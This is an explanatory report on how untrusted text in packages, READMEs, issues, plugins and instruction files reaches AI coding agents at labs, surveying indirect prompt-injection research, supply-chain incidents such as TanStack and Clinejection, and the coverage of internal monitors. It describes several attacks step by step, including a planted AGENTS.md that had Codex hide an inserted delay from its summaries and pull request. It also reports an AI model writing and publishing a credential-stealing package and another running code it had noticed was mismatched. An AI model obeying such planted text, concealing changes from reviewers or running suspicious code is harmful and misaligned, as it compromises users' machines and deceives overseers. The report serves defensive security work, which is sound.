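# How untrusted text reaches coding and research agents inside AI labs

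## How outside text becomes an instruction to an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or stops to ask a person. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, use agents for their own programming and research. These agents read a lot of material written by people outside the lab, such as software packages, bug reports, documentation, papers and web data. An attacker can also write such material and put instructions in it for an agent to encounter while doing a job for someone else. This attack is called an *indirect prompt injection*, and it succeeds if the agent carries out the instructions.

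Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, whereas an ordinary program follows a fixed script. The software around the model, called the *harness*, assembles the text the model reads and carries out the actions it chooses. (Anthropic sometimes uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model works under.) The model's *context* is all the text it receives at a given step. The model chooses its next action using only this context and what it learned in training, so any sentence in the context can affect that action, whoever wrote it.

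### One repair, and what the agent reads on the way

Suppose an engineer at a lab asks a coding agent to find out why a training script crashes. Each step in this invented example is routine for the coding agents now on sale.

The harness puts other text in front of the engineer's request to the model: general instructions from whoever set up the agent, descriptions of the available tools, and usually an *instruction file*. This file is a plain document, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that sits among the project's files and that the harness loads as guidance from the project's owner. It might explain how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Staff wrote the file in the lab's own project, but an outside project that the agent downloads can contain its own, and strangers can propose edits to such files in a pull request (a request to merge a change into a project).

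The agent opens the script, runs it, and gets an error from inside an open-source data-loading library. It reads the library's source code and its README, the project's introductory page. A web search for the error message turns up a documentation page and a discussion on the code-hosting site GitHub, where somebody recommends an older version of a helper package. The agent installs that version, reads what the installer prints, and runs the script again. If the script follows a published method, the agent may also fetch the paper. It then writes a fix and opens a pull request for a colleague to review.

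The engineer wrote one sentence of the text the agent read. Colleagues wrote the script and the instruction file, and outsiders wrote nearly everything the agent read after the crash. The agent would not have fixed the script without reading the outsiders' text.

Some of the text also stays with the agent after the original page is gone from its context. When a long task fills the context, the harness has the model write a summary and continue from there, and many agents save notes for later sessions. Anthropic (2026), in a reply to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on agent security, describes an attacker who plants misleading content in documents that an agent handles routinely, so that the agent itself saves the content to memory. Any scan of the original document would have happened long before the agent acts on the note. Instruction files carry the same risk.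 *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post of May 2026, lists CLAUDE.md files among the places from which an injection would load again every time the agent starts.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Harnesses tag parts of the sequence by origin, which can be the operator (whoever deployed the agent), the user, the model's own earlier output, or a tool result. Labs train their models to rank these origins. An operator's rule should outweigh a user's wish, and a tool result should count as information with no authority. Web pages, READMEs and discussion threads mostly arrive as tool results, at the bottom of the ranking. An instruction file ranks higher because the harness presents it as the owner's guidance.

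The ranking is only a tendency that the model picked up in training. A database can store a customer's name in a separate field that it never runs as a command, but a language model has no such field. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models give more weight to a passage's style than to its tag. In one example, a request for drug-making instructions included a few extra lines written like a model's private reasoning, with a made-up policy that permitted the request. The added lines overrode the safety training of models such as gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", discussed the paper on his blog in 2026 and described a related result from August. Researchers found a way to replay one model's hidden reasoning into another, and models were much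 more likely to follow instructions that arrived in that form. The companies have since blocked the replay. Both results concern the labels that harnesses use to mark a web page as untrusted, though neither directly shows how a frontier coding agent treats such a page.

Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because honest outside text is full of instructions that the agent should follow. A README, for example, lists what to install and the command that starts the tests. Willison imagines a malicious package whose documentation asks the reader to fetch some model files with a small helper program before testing. The helper is the attacker's, but the request looks normal. Anthropic conceded in its reply to NIST that an agent has "no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from injected instructions". Labs train their models to recognise injections and also add filters.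 In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton (2026), writes that attack success rates keep falling but have not reached zero.

The ranking gives no protection if the attacker's words reach the agent as the user's own message. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. This was a *direct* injection. Because the employee supplied the text, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect. An indirect injection enters lower in the ranking, so it is harder to carry out, but the attacker does not have to fool an employee first.

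### What a hijacked agent can do

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Clinton defines untrusted content as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, which includes outside email, the open web and public code repositories.

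It is hard to stop an agent from leaking data while still letting it browse the web. Claude's chat product remembers facts about its user and can open web pages, so Anthropic tried to prevent attackers from extracting those facts through web addresses. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, so an attacker could not have it paste secrets into an invented address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison recounted in July 2026 that Ayush Paul built a site of nested links, one for each letter of the alphabet, with a page that persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

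The agent in the repair above has all three ingredients unless the lab restricts its network access. Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because a compromised agent then has nowhere to send what it finds. But an attacker can sometimes receive data through a permitted destination. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The list had to permit the upload address because Cowork runs on it. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry a key from another account.

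The trifecta models theft but leaves out sabotage. An attacker who wants to spoil an experiment or slip a flaw into a training script needs no channel out of the lab, because the agent can do the damage through its ordinary output. Network limits do little to prevent this, so the lab depends on whoever reviews the agent's changes to catch it.

### Steering an agent, running code, training a model

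Discussions of "poisoned" repositories often run together several kinds of harm that work differently and call for different defences.

A README can steer an agent when the model reads the text and acts on it. The effect lasts as long as the text stays in the context or in saved notes.

Code in a repository can run even if the model never reads it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws in Claude Code that allowed this. In the simplest, a downloaded project contained a settings file that defined a startup command, and Claude Code ran the command before asking the user whether to trust the folder. The fix was to ignore the project's settings until the user had answered. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to unpack an archive and then run a harmless-looking program, which loaded a malicious file from the archive in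 place of a standard component. Simon Willison first classified this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model had never obeyed a malicious instruction.

The repository may also end up in training data, where it can shape a future model. That effect comes much later and is present wherever the model is used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) admits that the company's safeguards could be less effective against a model poisoned by a competent human adversary, since the poison might include detailed directions on what to do and how to coordinate. Anthropic automatically filters much of its training data, but not all of it, and does spot checks by hand.

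A defence against one of these kinds can be useless against another. The usual precautions against hostile code are pinning a package's version, verifying its signature and reading its source, but Anthropic's engineers note that these precautions miss prompt injection. The kinds also combine. In Willison's imagined package, a sentence in the documentation steers the agent, which then runs a harmful program.

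### Who can write the text, and whose agent reads it

*Seeding* means placing text where an agent may later read it. How hard this is depends on who can write to the source. Anyone can put up a web page. Changing a popular software package requires the maintainer's cooperation or password. Only staff can post in an internal chat channel, but they paste outside text into it.

*Targeting* means getting a chosen organisation's agents, rather than everyone's, to act on the text, so it depends on whose agents read it. A popular package reaches thousands of companies, so an agent elsewhere is likely to act on malicious text in it first and expose the attack. Anyone with a free account can comment on a lab's own public repository, and the lab's agents are the most likely to read the comment.

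An agent that reads a text can lead another agent to act on it. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helps with security incidents and has no permission to change code. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human was present, the agent found the cause of the fault and messaged another agent that could write code to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. No attacker was involved, and the result was useful. But a request can evidently pass from an agent that only reads to one that writes, and Anthropic's engineers warn that an injection is more effective if the second agent trusts the first more than it would trust a web page.

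### What labs have published about their own agents

Anthropic has published the most detail. Clinton writes that as of July 2026 one internal system, similar to the company's workplace agent Claude Tag, wrote more than half of the code Anthropic submitted in pull requests. It works in temporary virtual machines without access to production keys, and a person reviews the code before it is merged. The share is higher across all uses of Claude. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic post from June 2026, put it at over 80 percent of merged code in May, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, reports "a large majority" of production code in August. These are the company's own counts, and lines of code are a loose measure of work, but they show that most of what the lab ships draws on what agents have read.

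Much less is public about what these agents may read. According to the February risk report, some of Anthropic's autonomous coding agents run in sandboxes (closed-off environments) and some do not. Safeguards for the most common agents include a whitelist of websites and access to some internal tools, but the appendix describing these safeguards doesn't name the sites or tools. Staff sometimes run small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, usually with restricted permissions. Clinton writes that the incident agent reads production logs and internal chat. He counts its untrusted content as "none" because only an insider or a compromised account could plant an instruction there. He also describes other agents that read questionnaire answers and notices from vendors, so there is a documented case of outside text reaching an agent inside a lab. The coding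 agents are also assumed to read packages, discussion threads and papers, as in the repair above, but this is an inference from how the public products work.

Anthropic is more open about how little human approval adds. The February report describes staff review of proposed commands as weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, and most users approve code changes automatically. Two members of the Claude Code team told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. The classifier may well be better at this than people are, since only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic study refused a plainly dangerous command.

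Monitoring after the fact supplements the approvals. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog rud.is, lists how much internal traffic this monitoring covers. One monitor checks all the extended-thinking output from common agent harnesses, but it doesn't check the model's input. A second monitor checks both input and output, but it samples only 25 percent of consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involves tools. A planted instruction is part of the model's input, so the first monitor could catch only its effects.

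There is even less information about the other labs. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, covers a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information, including how they use their models internally.

Anthropic's August report includes one prompt injection scenario, in which an attacker hijacks an agent that has broad internet access and an exemption from the company's safety filters, and uses it to work on biological weapons. As rud.is relays the argument, anyone who could reliably hijack such agents would already be doing it for free computing, and no significant operation of that kind has come to light. This is fair evidence against large-scale hijacking, but we can't infer much from it about a state attacker that wants one lab's research, has no use for free computing, and would try to avoid notice.

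## Open-source packages, repositories and plugins

In the invented repair, an open-source library caused the crash, and the agent worked around it by installing another package. Programmers call such outside software a *dependency*. They download most dependencies from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, or copy a whole repository (a project's files and their history) from GitHub. Anyone can publish on these sites, and an agent may both read and run what it finds there.

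A dependency can affect an agent at several points. The agent or its user chooses a package, and the installer may run some of the package's code. The agent may then read the README and source, follow the setup steps, and load an instruction file that the package has left in the project. At some of these points an attack needs only ordinary malware, which has already reached OpenAI through a dependency. At others, the attack works only if a model reads some text and acts on it.

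### Choosing the package

Agents often get package names from documentation. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) quotes the researcher Alon Hertz, who argues that agents treat a vendor's documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either. If he is right, anyone who can edit that documentation can influence what agents install.

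Models sometimes make up plausible package names, and an attacker can register such a name before an agent tries to install it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a related accident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test whose isolation from the internet had failed, Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions that mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. The model wrote the package itself, included code to steal credentials, and published it on PyPI, apparently assuming it was still in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. At least one was a security company's scanner, so the count is weak evidence of how often developers or their agents install an unclaimed name.

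A third party can also choose which packages an agent installs. Coding agents can load *skills*, bundles of instructions and scripts for a particular job, and some skills manage a project's dependencies. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* covers this problem in Claude Code. If a developer asks for a library that makes web requests, the agent might hand the task to the skill, which picks a library and installs it. Red Sky Alliance points out that the agent trusts the skill as much as it trusts the command that runs the tests.

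Attackers have used an agent's recommendation in at least one real intrusion. According to Trent, the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026 that an attacker had taken over an active coding-assistant session at a software company. The assistant recommended a poisoned PyPI package, which stole the company's GitHub credentials once installed, and a worm then spread to about 100 internal repositories. Trent doesn't explain how the attacker took over the session, which matters because someone who fully controls a session may not need to trick the agent.

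### Installing it

npm lets a package include scripts that run during installation. In May 2026 an attacker used this feature against users of TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. One of the affected libraries has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*.

TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the attack, which did not involve stealing a maintainer's password, to 10 May. That day the attacker copied one of the project's GitHub repositories under an unrelated name, which kept it out of searches for copies, and added a large malicious script. The change carried the author name "claude" and an invented address, presumably to pass for the work of Anthropic's agent. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request with a bland title about simplifying the build.

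GitHub can run automated jobs, called *CI workflows*, when a pull request arrives. A maintainer normally has to approve these jobs before they run on a newcomer's pull request. TanStack had set up one job, which measured the size of the finished library, with a trigger that skips this approval. The job built the attacker's code, which ran the malicious script.

The script tampered with the project's cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse. GitHub saved the altered cache under the key that TanStack's release job would look up. Two minutes later the attacker changed the pull request so that it showed no edits, closed it and deleted the branch, but the cache stayed. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's programs. The programs searched the job's memory for the short-lived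 credential that npm accepts as proof that a release comes from TanStack, then used it to publish directly to npm. A second merge set off the same sequence. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared, two of each. TanStack published this account the same day and listed some points it still had to confirm, including the log evidence for the cache step.

On any machine that installed one of these versions, the malware collected cloud keys, GitHub credentials and SSH keys, and sent them out through an encrypted messenger's file service. It also found other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the malware inside. An outside researcher posted a full analysis about 20 minutes after the releases appeared, while TanStack had no alarm that would have caught them. The malicious versions stayed available for longer because npm doesn't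 let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack also admits it was partly lucky, because the malware broke the project's tests and so made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker could have continued for hours.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malware from the attack infected two employee devices. The malware got into some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could reach and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, or had altered its software. These are OpenAI's own findings, though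 it hired an outside forensics firm to help.

TanStack's jobs and npm's installer ran the malicious code automatically, so the attackers didn't need to inject instructions into an AI agent. OpenAI does not specify whether a person or a coding agent started the installation on the two devices, but the malware would have run either way. The only sign of an AI agent in the published accounts is the forged name on the attackers' change.

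Six weeks earlier, on 31 March, attackers had published a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a CI workflow that the company uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran it. The workflow had access to a signing certificate, but OpenAI concluded that the malware probably didn't steal it, partly because of the order in which the steps ran. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributes the compromise to UNC1069, a North Korean group that had taken over the maintainer's npm account.

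Both attacks reached whoever installed the malicious versions, and neither seems to have been aimed at OpenAI. The TanStack attack was part of a campaign that compromised over 170 packages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. The Next Web reports that the compromised packages included releases from the French lab Mistral AI, so a lab's own software can also carry malware to its users.

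### Reading the README and source

In July 2026 Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that asking an agent to inspect a library as a precaution before using it can itself let an attacker in. For the test in the institute's *Exploit Brief*, they added a few files to geopy, an ordinary Python library for looking up locations. A short note in the README recommended running a security-check script before opening a pull request. The script mentioned well-known code-checking tools but also started a malicious program. None of geopy's own code called the script or the program.

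Khlaaf and Milanov expected Claude Code to look at the program before running it, so they added a decoy, the source code of a harmless security checker with a matching name. They also copied some of the decoy's text into the malicious program so that a quick inspection would suggest the program had been built from that source code.

They then asked the agents to "perform security testing" on the folder. Claude Code ran in auto mode, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran in the equivalent auto-review mode. Neither had any plugins or special settings. The agents read the README, examined the script and the program, decided they were safe, and ran them without asking the user. The researchers had designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code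 but ran it anyway.

The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. They also asked the agents to test the code, which normally involves running code, so the agents might have behaved differently if told only to read it. The demonstration ends once the hostile program runs and doesn't include a sandbox escape. Even so, the set-up resembles practice at Anthropic, where auto mode is the norm.

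In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, planted a more obvious instruction than the note in the geopy README. It told AI agents to delete the tests and code that used jqwik. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The geopy note contained less for a filter to flag, because real projects often recommend running a script before a pull request.

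Khlaaf and Milanov believe that the problem can't be fixed in the model. They advise organisations with safety-critical operations not to let an agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted data. For a lab, this would rule out most coding agents, including the one in the repair. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees about the underlying weakness but blames a common arrangement in which a single process can read untrusted text, run commands and reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. A lab could follow his advice by giving the reviewing agent no means of running code. That would stop the geopy attack, but the agent could no longer test anything, and planted text could still lead it to approve a bad library.

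### Following the setup steps

Coding agents are often asked to get an unfamiliar project running. Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding AI security flaws, built a repository that attacks an agent doing this. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a fake deployment tool whose instructions list two routine commands, one to install its requirements and one to initialise it. Trying to use the tool before initialising it produces an error message that names the command to run.

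The developer in the demonstration gave Claude Code the link and asked it to get the project running. Claude Code installed the requirements, tried the tool, hit the error and ran the suggested command. That command started a script that looked up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), which normally translates names into network addresses. The researchers controlled the record, and the script ran its contents as a second command, which opened a connection that gave them full use of the developer's command line. The developer saw only two lines of output, reporting that the platform was initialising and the environment was ready.

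Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository contained no malicious code for a scanner to find, and that an attacker could change the payload at any time by editing the record. The first point is true only of the final payload, because the script in the repository fetched text from a stranger's server and ran it as a command. A careful reviewer would have questioned that line. Hall and Engelbrecht report one successful attack and no success rate.

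The demonstration also leaves some doubt about how much the agent mattered, since a person in a hurry would probably have run the same command after the same error. Claude Code ran it without anyone watching and without checking what the script would fetch. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including scripts and anything they download. A list of permitted network destinations would also help, because it should block the connection back to the attacker even if the DNS lookup still gets through.

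### Loading an instruction file that the package wrote

A package that is already running can write its own instruction file. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tried this on Codex in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The team wrote a malicious library and a small Go program that used it and printed a greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and the developer asked it to change the greeting.

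The library first checked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment. If the setting was missing, the library behaved normally, so a developer who tested it on a laptop would have seen nothing odd. If the setting was there, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute pause to the start of the program, not mention the pause in its summaries or the pull request, and add a comment instructing any other AI that summarised the change not to mention it either. Codex found the file and followed the instructions.

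The test used a toy program and a crude change. NVIDIA acknowledges that the library could already run code before Codex read the planted file. It reports that OpenAI accepted the finding but concluded that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk already posed by any compromised dependency.

An attacker can sometimes supply an instruction file without running any code. The AI Now Institute's attack also worked when the instructions were in a CLAUDE.md file, or the Codex equivalent, inside the library. The institute's researchers suspect that the agents are more lenient towards these files than towards a README.

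### What the agent adds to a compromised dependency

Whether OpenAI's reply is right depends on what the attacker wants. It is largely right about theft from an employee's computer. The TanStack malware took credentials from OpenAI's repositories without using a model, and a library that can write an instruction file can usually read the files next to it.

In NVIDIA's test, however, the library could do little with its access by itself. It had no internet access, so it could not easily send anything to an attacker. It could have edited the program directly, but a reviewer might have noticed a change that nobody had asked for. By steering Codex, the library could get its change into the agent's pull request, which is the work that leaves such an environment, along with a description meant to hide the change. An agent can also fit a change to code that the attacker has never seen, while an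 ordinary script would need to know in advance what to look for. The method would therefore be more useful for sabotage, for example of a training script, than for theft. NVIDIA tested only the pause, so it is unclear whether Codex would also have written and hidden a subtle flaw.

OpenAI's reply doesn't apply to the geopy attack, where no hostile code was running until the agent started it. The agent compromised the computer by running code from a suspicious download, whereas a scanner that only read the files would not have run it. The 0DIN attack also began with no hostile code running, but its repository might have tricked a human developer in the same way.

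Malware that already has full access to a machine can still make use of the coding agents installed there. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an attacking AI agent broke into the software pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner, and then published a malicious extension for a popular code editor. The extension started whichever coding agents it found on the victim's computer, in their most permissive mode, and prompted them to collect and send out credentials. Ordinary malware could have done the same search, but using the agents saved the attacker from writing the code for it, and defenders may be slower to suspect a tool that developers use every day. Elsewhere in the campaign, Claude Code refused instructions that the attacker had planted in a project's configuration file.

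Malware can also persist through an agent's settings. Trent writes that malware related to the TanStack worm adds startup commands to Claude Code's settings, so that it runs whenever a session begins. Uninstalling the infected package doesn't remove these commands, because the settings are stored outside it.

### Plugins that change after review

Plugins combine most of these problems. A plugin can contain skills, scripts, commands and connections to outside services, so it can both steer the model with text and run code. Red Hat (2026) notes that the components of a Claude Code plugin run without a sandbox and with the user's full permissions. A skill can call a command that starts a script that contacts an outside server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin. Reinstalling the plugin fetches whatever its publisher currently offers, with no check against an earlier version.

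Plugins are also becoming easier to move between products. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and two other companies published a shared plugin format in August 2026. It also cites Yang and colleagues, who tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96 percent of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and between 71.6 and 74 percent on Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba. Those rates can't be assumed to apply to Claude Code or Codex, which use different models and safeguards.

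Counts of bad skills in public collections vary widely. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical issue in about 13.4 percent of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed only 157 as malicious, or under 0.2 percent. The figures measure different things because Snyk's critical issues include mistakes such as exposed passwords. Chandran and Kavitha investigated a real incident in which a legitimate, digitally signed coding agent delivered and ran a credential-stealing attack.

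Some marketplaces try to prevent unwanted changes to a plugin by *pinning* it. After a review, the marketplace records the plugin's commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of the reviewed version, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. In September 2026 the security company AIR published *Plugin4Shell*, which disclosed a flaw of the same name that bypasses this check in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

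The four agents requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it. With Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch (a separate line of changes) named after the pinned version's 40-character fingerprint. If the attacker also made it the default branch, the version-control program git could fetch it instead of the reviewed code, and the agent would still treat the installation as correct. Gemini CLI had a different weakness with the same result. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so a swap could automatically reach people who had installed a harmless version earlier, once the marketplace next changed its pin.

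The attacker must control a plugin's repository, and the code host must allow a branch name that looks like a fingerprint. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that GitHub bans such names, while Bitbucket and privately run servers allow them. GitHub cited its ban in response to the finding. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.

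AIR argues that control of a repository is easy enough to get. In its earlier research, a plugin it built spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. AIR also found 925 skills in active use that had been taken over from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents. Both counts are AIR's own, and the company has an interest in large numbers because it sells tools for scanning agent add-ons. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the news came out, and Google has retired Gemini CLI without fixing the flaw.

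In both Plugin4Shell and the TanStack attack, software accepted a label without checking the contents behind it, so neither attack had to fool a model. TanStack's release job calculated the cache key from the project's list of exact package versions. That list hadn't changed, so the key still matched after the attacker replaced the cached contents.

Claude Code and Codex are the labs' own products, but there is no public figure for how many marketplace plugins the labs' staff install. It is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one, that attackers could break into a lab through a plugin. They have already done so through a package.

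### Pinned versions, waiting periods and internal mirrors

Pinning works for ordinary packages as well as plugins. A project can list the exact version of everything it uses and identify each by its fingerprint. OpenAI blamed the Axios incident partly on a workflow that used a movable label instead of a fixed version. But a pin only preserves the version someone chose, so it doesn't help when an agent installs a package for the first time, and any instruction planted in the pinned version stays there. Pinning also doesn't control what the code fetches when it runs, so the 0DIN repository's fingerprint could have stayed the same while the command it fetched changed from day to day.

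A waiting period is the defense best suited to the attacks that reached OpenAI. Package managers can refuse any release younger than a chosen age, which gives others time to find malware in it. The public warning about TanStack came within about 20 minutes, so even a one-day delay would have kept the malicious versions out. OpenAI had started introducing such a rule after the Axios incident, but the two infected devices hadn't received it yet. OpenAI believes it would have prevented the download.

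The delay works only if somebody else notices the attack first. NVIDIA's library did nothing unusual outside Codex, and an attacker could go further and make a package misbehave only at one company, which would leave other users little to notice however long the lab waited. A patient attacker can also outlast the delay. Whoever planted the backdoor in the compression tool xz spent years building trust, and might have done so. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the lab makes exceptions. The rule covers releases on a registry, so it doesn't apply when an agent copies a repository straight from GitHub.

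An internal mirror, a company's own copy of a registry, is the strictest of the three because staff and agents can install only what it contains. Trent recommends sending agents' installations through such a proxy or a list of approved packages. A mirror would block most invented names and most packages that a stranger's documentation recommends, if network rules stop agents from bypassing it. Someone still has to decide which packages to include, and if an agent reviews the candidates and can run their code, attackers can use the geopy attack to get in through the review. Checking signatures wouldn't reliably exclude malicious packages either, because TanStack's own release pipeline published the malicious versions with valid signatures.

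All three controls also leave the text inside an approved package unchanged, including any sentence written for an agent. NVIDIA recommends monitoring projects for unexpected changes to AGENTS.md. That could have detected NVIDIA's own library changing the file, but it would have missed the note planted in the geopy README, which was there before the agent first opened the README.

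## Issues, pull requests and comments on public repositories

On a public repository, a stranger can often start the agent directly, whereas an attacker who hides text in a package has to wait for someone to install it. Many projects now use agents to sort new *issues* (the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a project's page) or to review pull requests, and the code host starts the agent as soon as an issue or pull request arrives.

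This arrangement is common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude this way, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. Some of those files may be unused.

### From a new issue to a command

Suppose an outsider files an issue on a project with a *triage agent*, which labels and answers new issues. GitHub starts a CI workflow on a temporary machine called a runner. The workflow copies the repository onto the runner and gives the agent its credentials, usually a key for the model provider and a short-lived token for acting on the repository. It then fills in a prompt template with the maintainers' instructions and the issue's title and text. The model reads the prompt and chooses tool calls, which the harness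 carries out with the token's permissions. The agent then adds a label or posts a comment.

This gives an attacker all three parts of Willison's trifecta. The agent can leak the secrets in its public reply, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive them.

Some workflows can be attacked through an issue even if the model has no tools. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines a template from GitHub's official collection that summarises new issues. The template inserts the model's answer into the shell command that posts the summary, so an attacker who can control the answer's wording through an issue can also control part of the command.

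Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, wrote a program that traces how an outsider's text reaches an agent, records what the agent can do, and rewrites the text until the attack works. They identified 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, though some need a maintainer to start the agent first. One of Google's official components labelled the issue text as untrusted and allowed the agent only a short list of commands. The program wrote a fake bug report that asked for routine diagnostics, and the agent used permitted commands to read credentials held by the process that had started it. Google has fixed this flaw.

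### The Cline release

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, which gave Claude a shell and pasted the issue's title directly into the prompt. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that the workflow left Cline's releases open to attack and published the details in *Clinejection* on 9 February 2026.

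Khan tested the attack on his own copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that looked like a tool's error message, with an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address began with Cline's name but could lead to code in an attacker's copy of the project. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. Installing the package ran a script inside it, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first.

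The agent's token could not change Cline's code, but the triage workflow shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. This allowed the same kind of cache attack that hit TanStack three months later. An attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, making GitHub discard the genuine entries, and then plant altered ones where the nightly job would look for them. That job's publishing credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

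Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January and received no answer. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of his post, according to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026). But when the company replaced the exposed credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source program. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Rizwan found no other change to the package, but whoever held the token could have shipped malware instead.

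An issue title probably led to the altered package. Accounts of this incident often state this as fact, but it is unproven. Khan noticed failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by his own public cache-poisoning tool. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm that the attacker used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

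### Credentials in the agent's reply

Two months later Aonan Guan, a security engineer, showed that agents from three companies would leak credentials through GitHub itself. He named the attack Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that direct ordinary malware. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him test it on products other than the first. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces his post.

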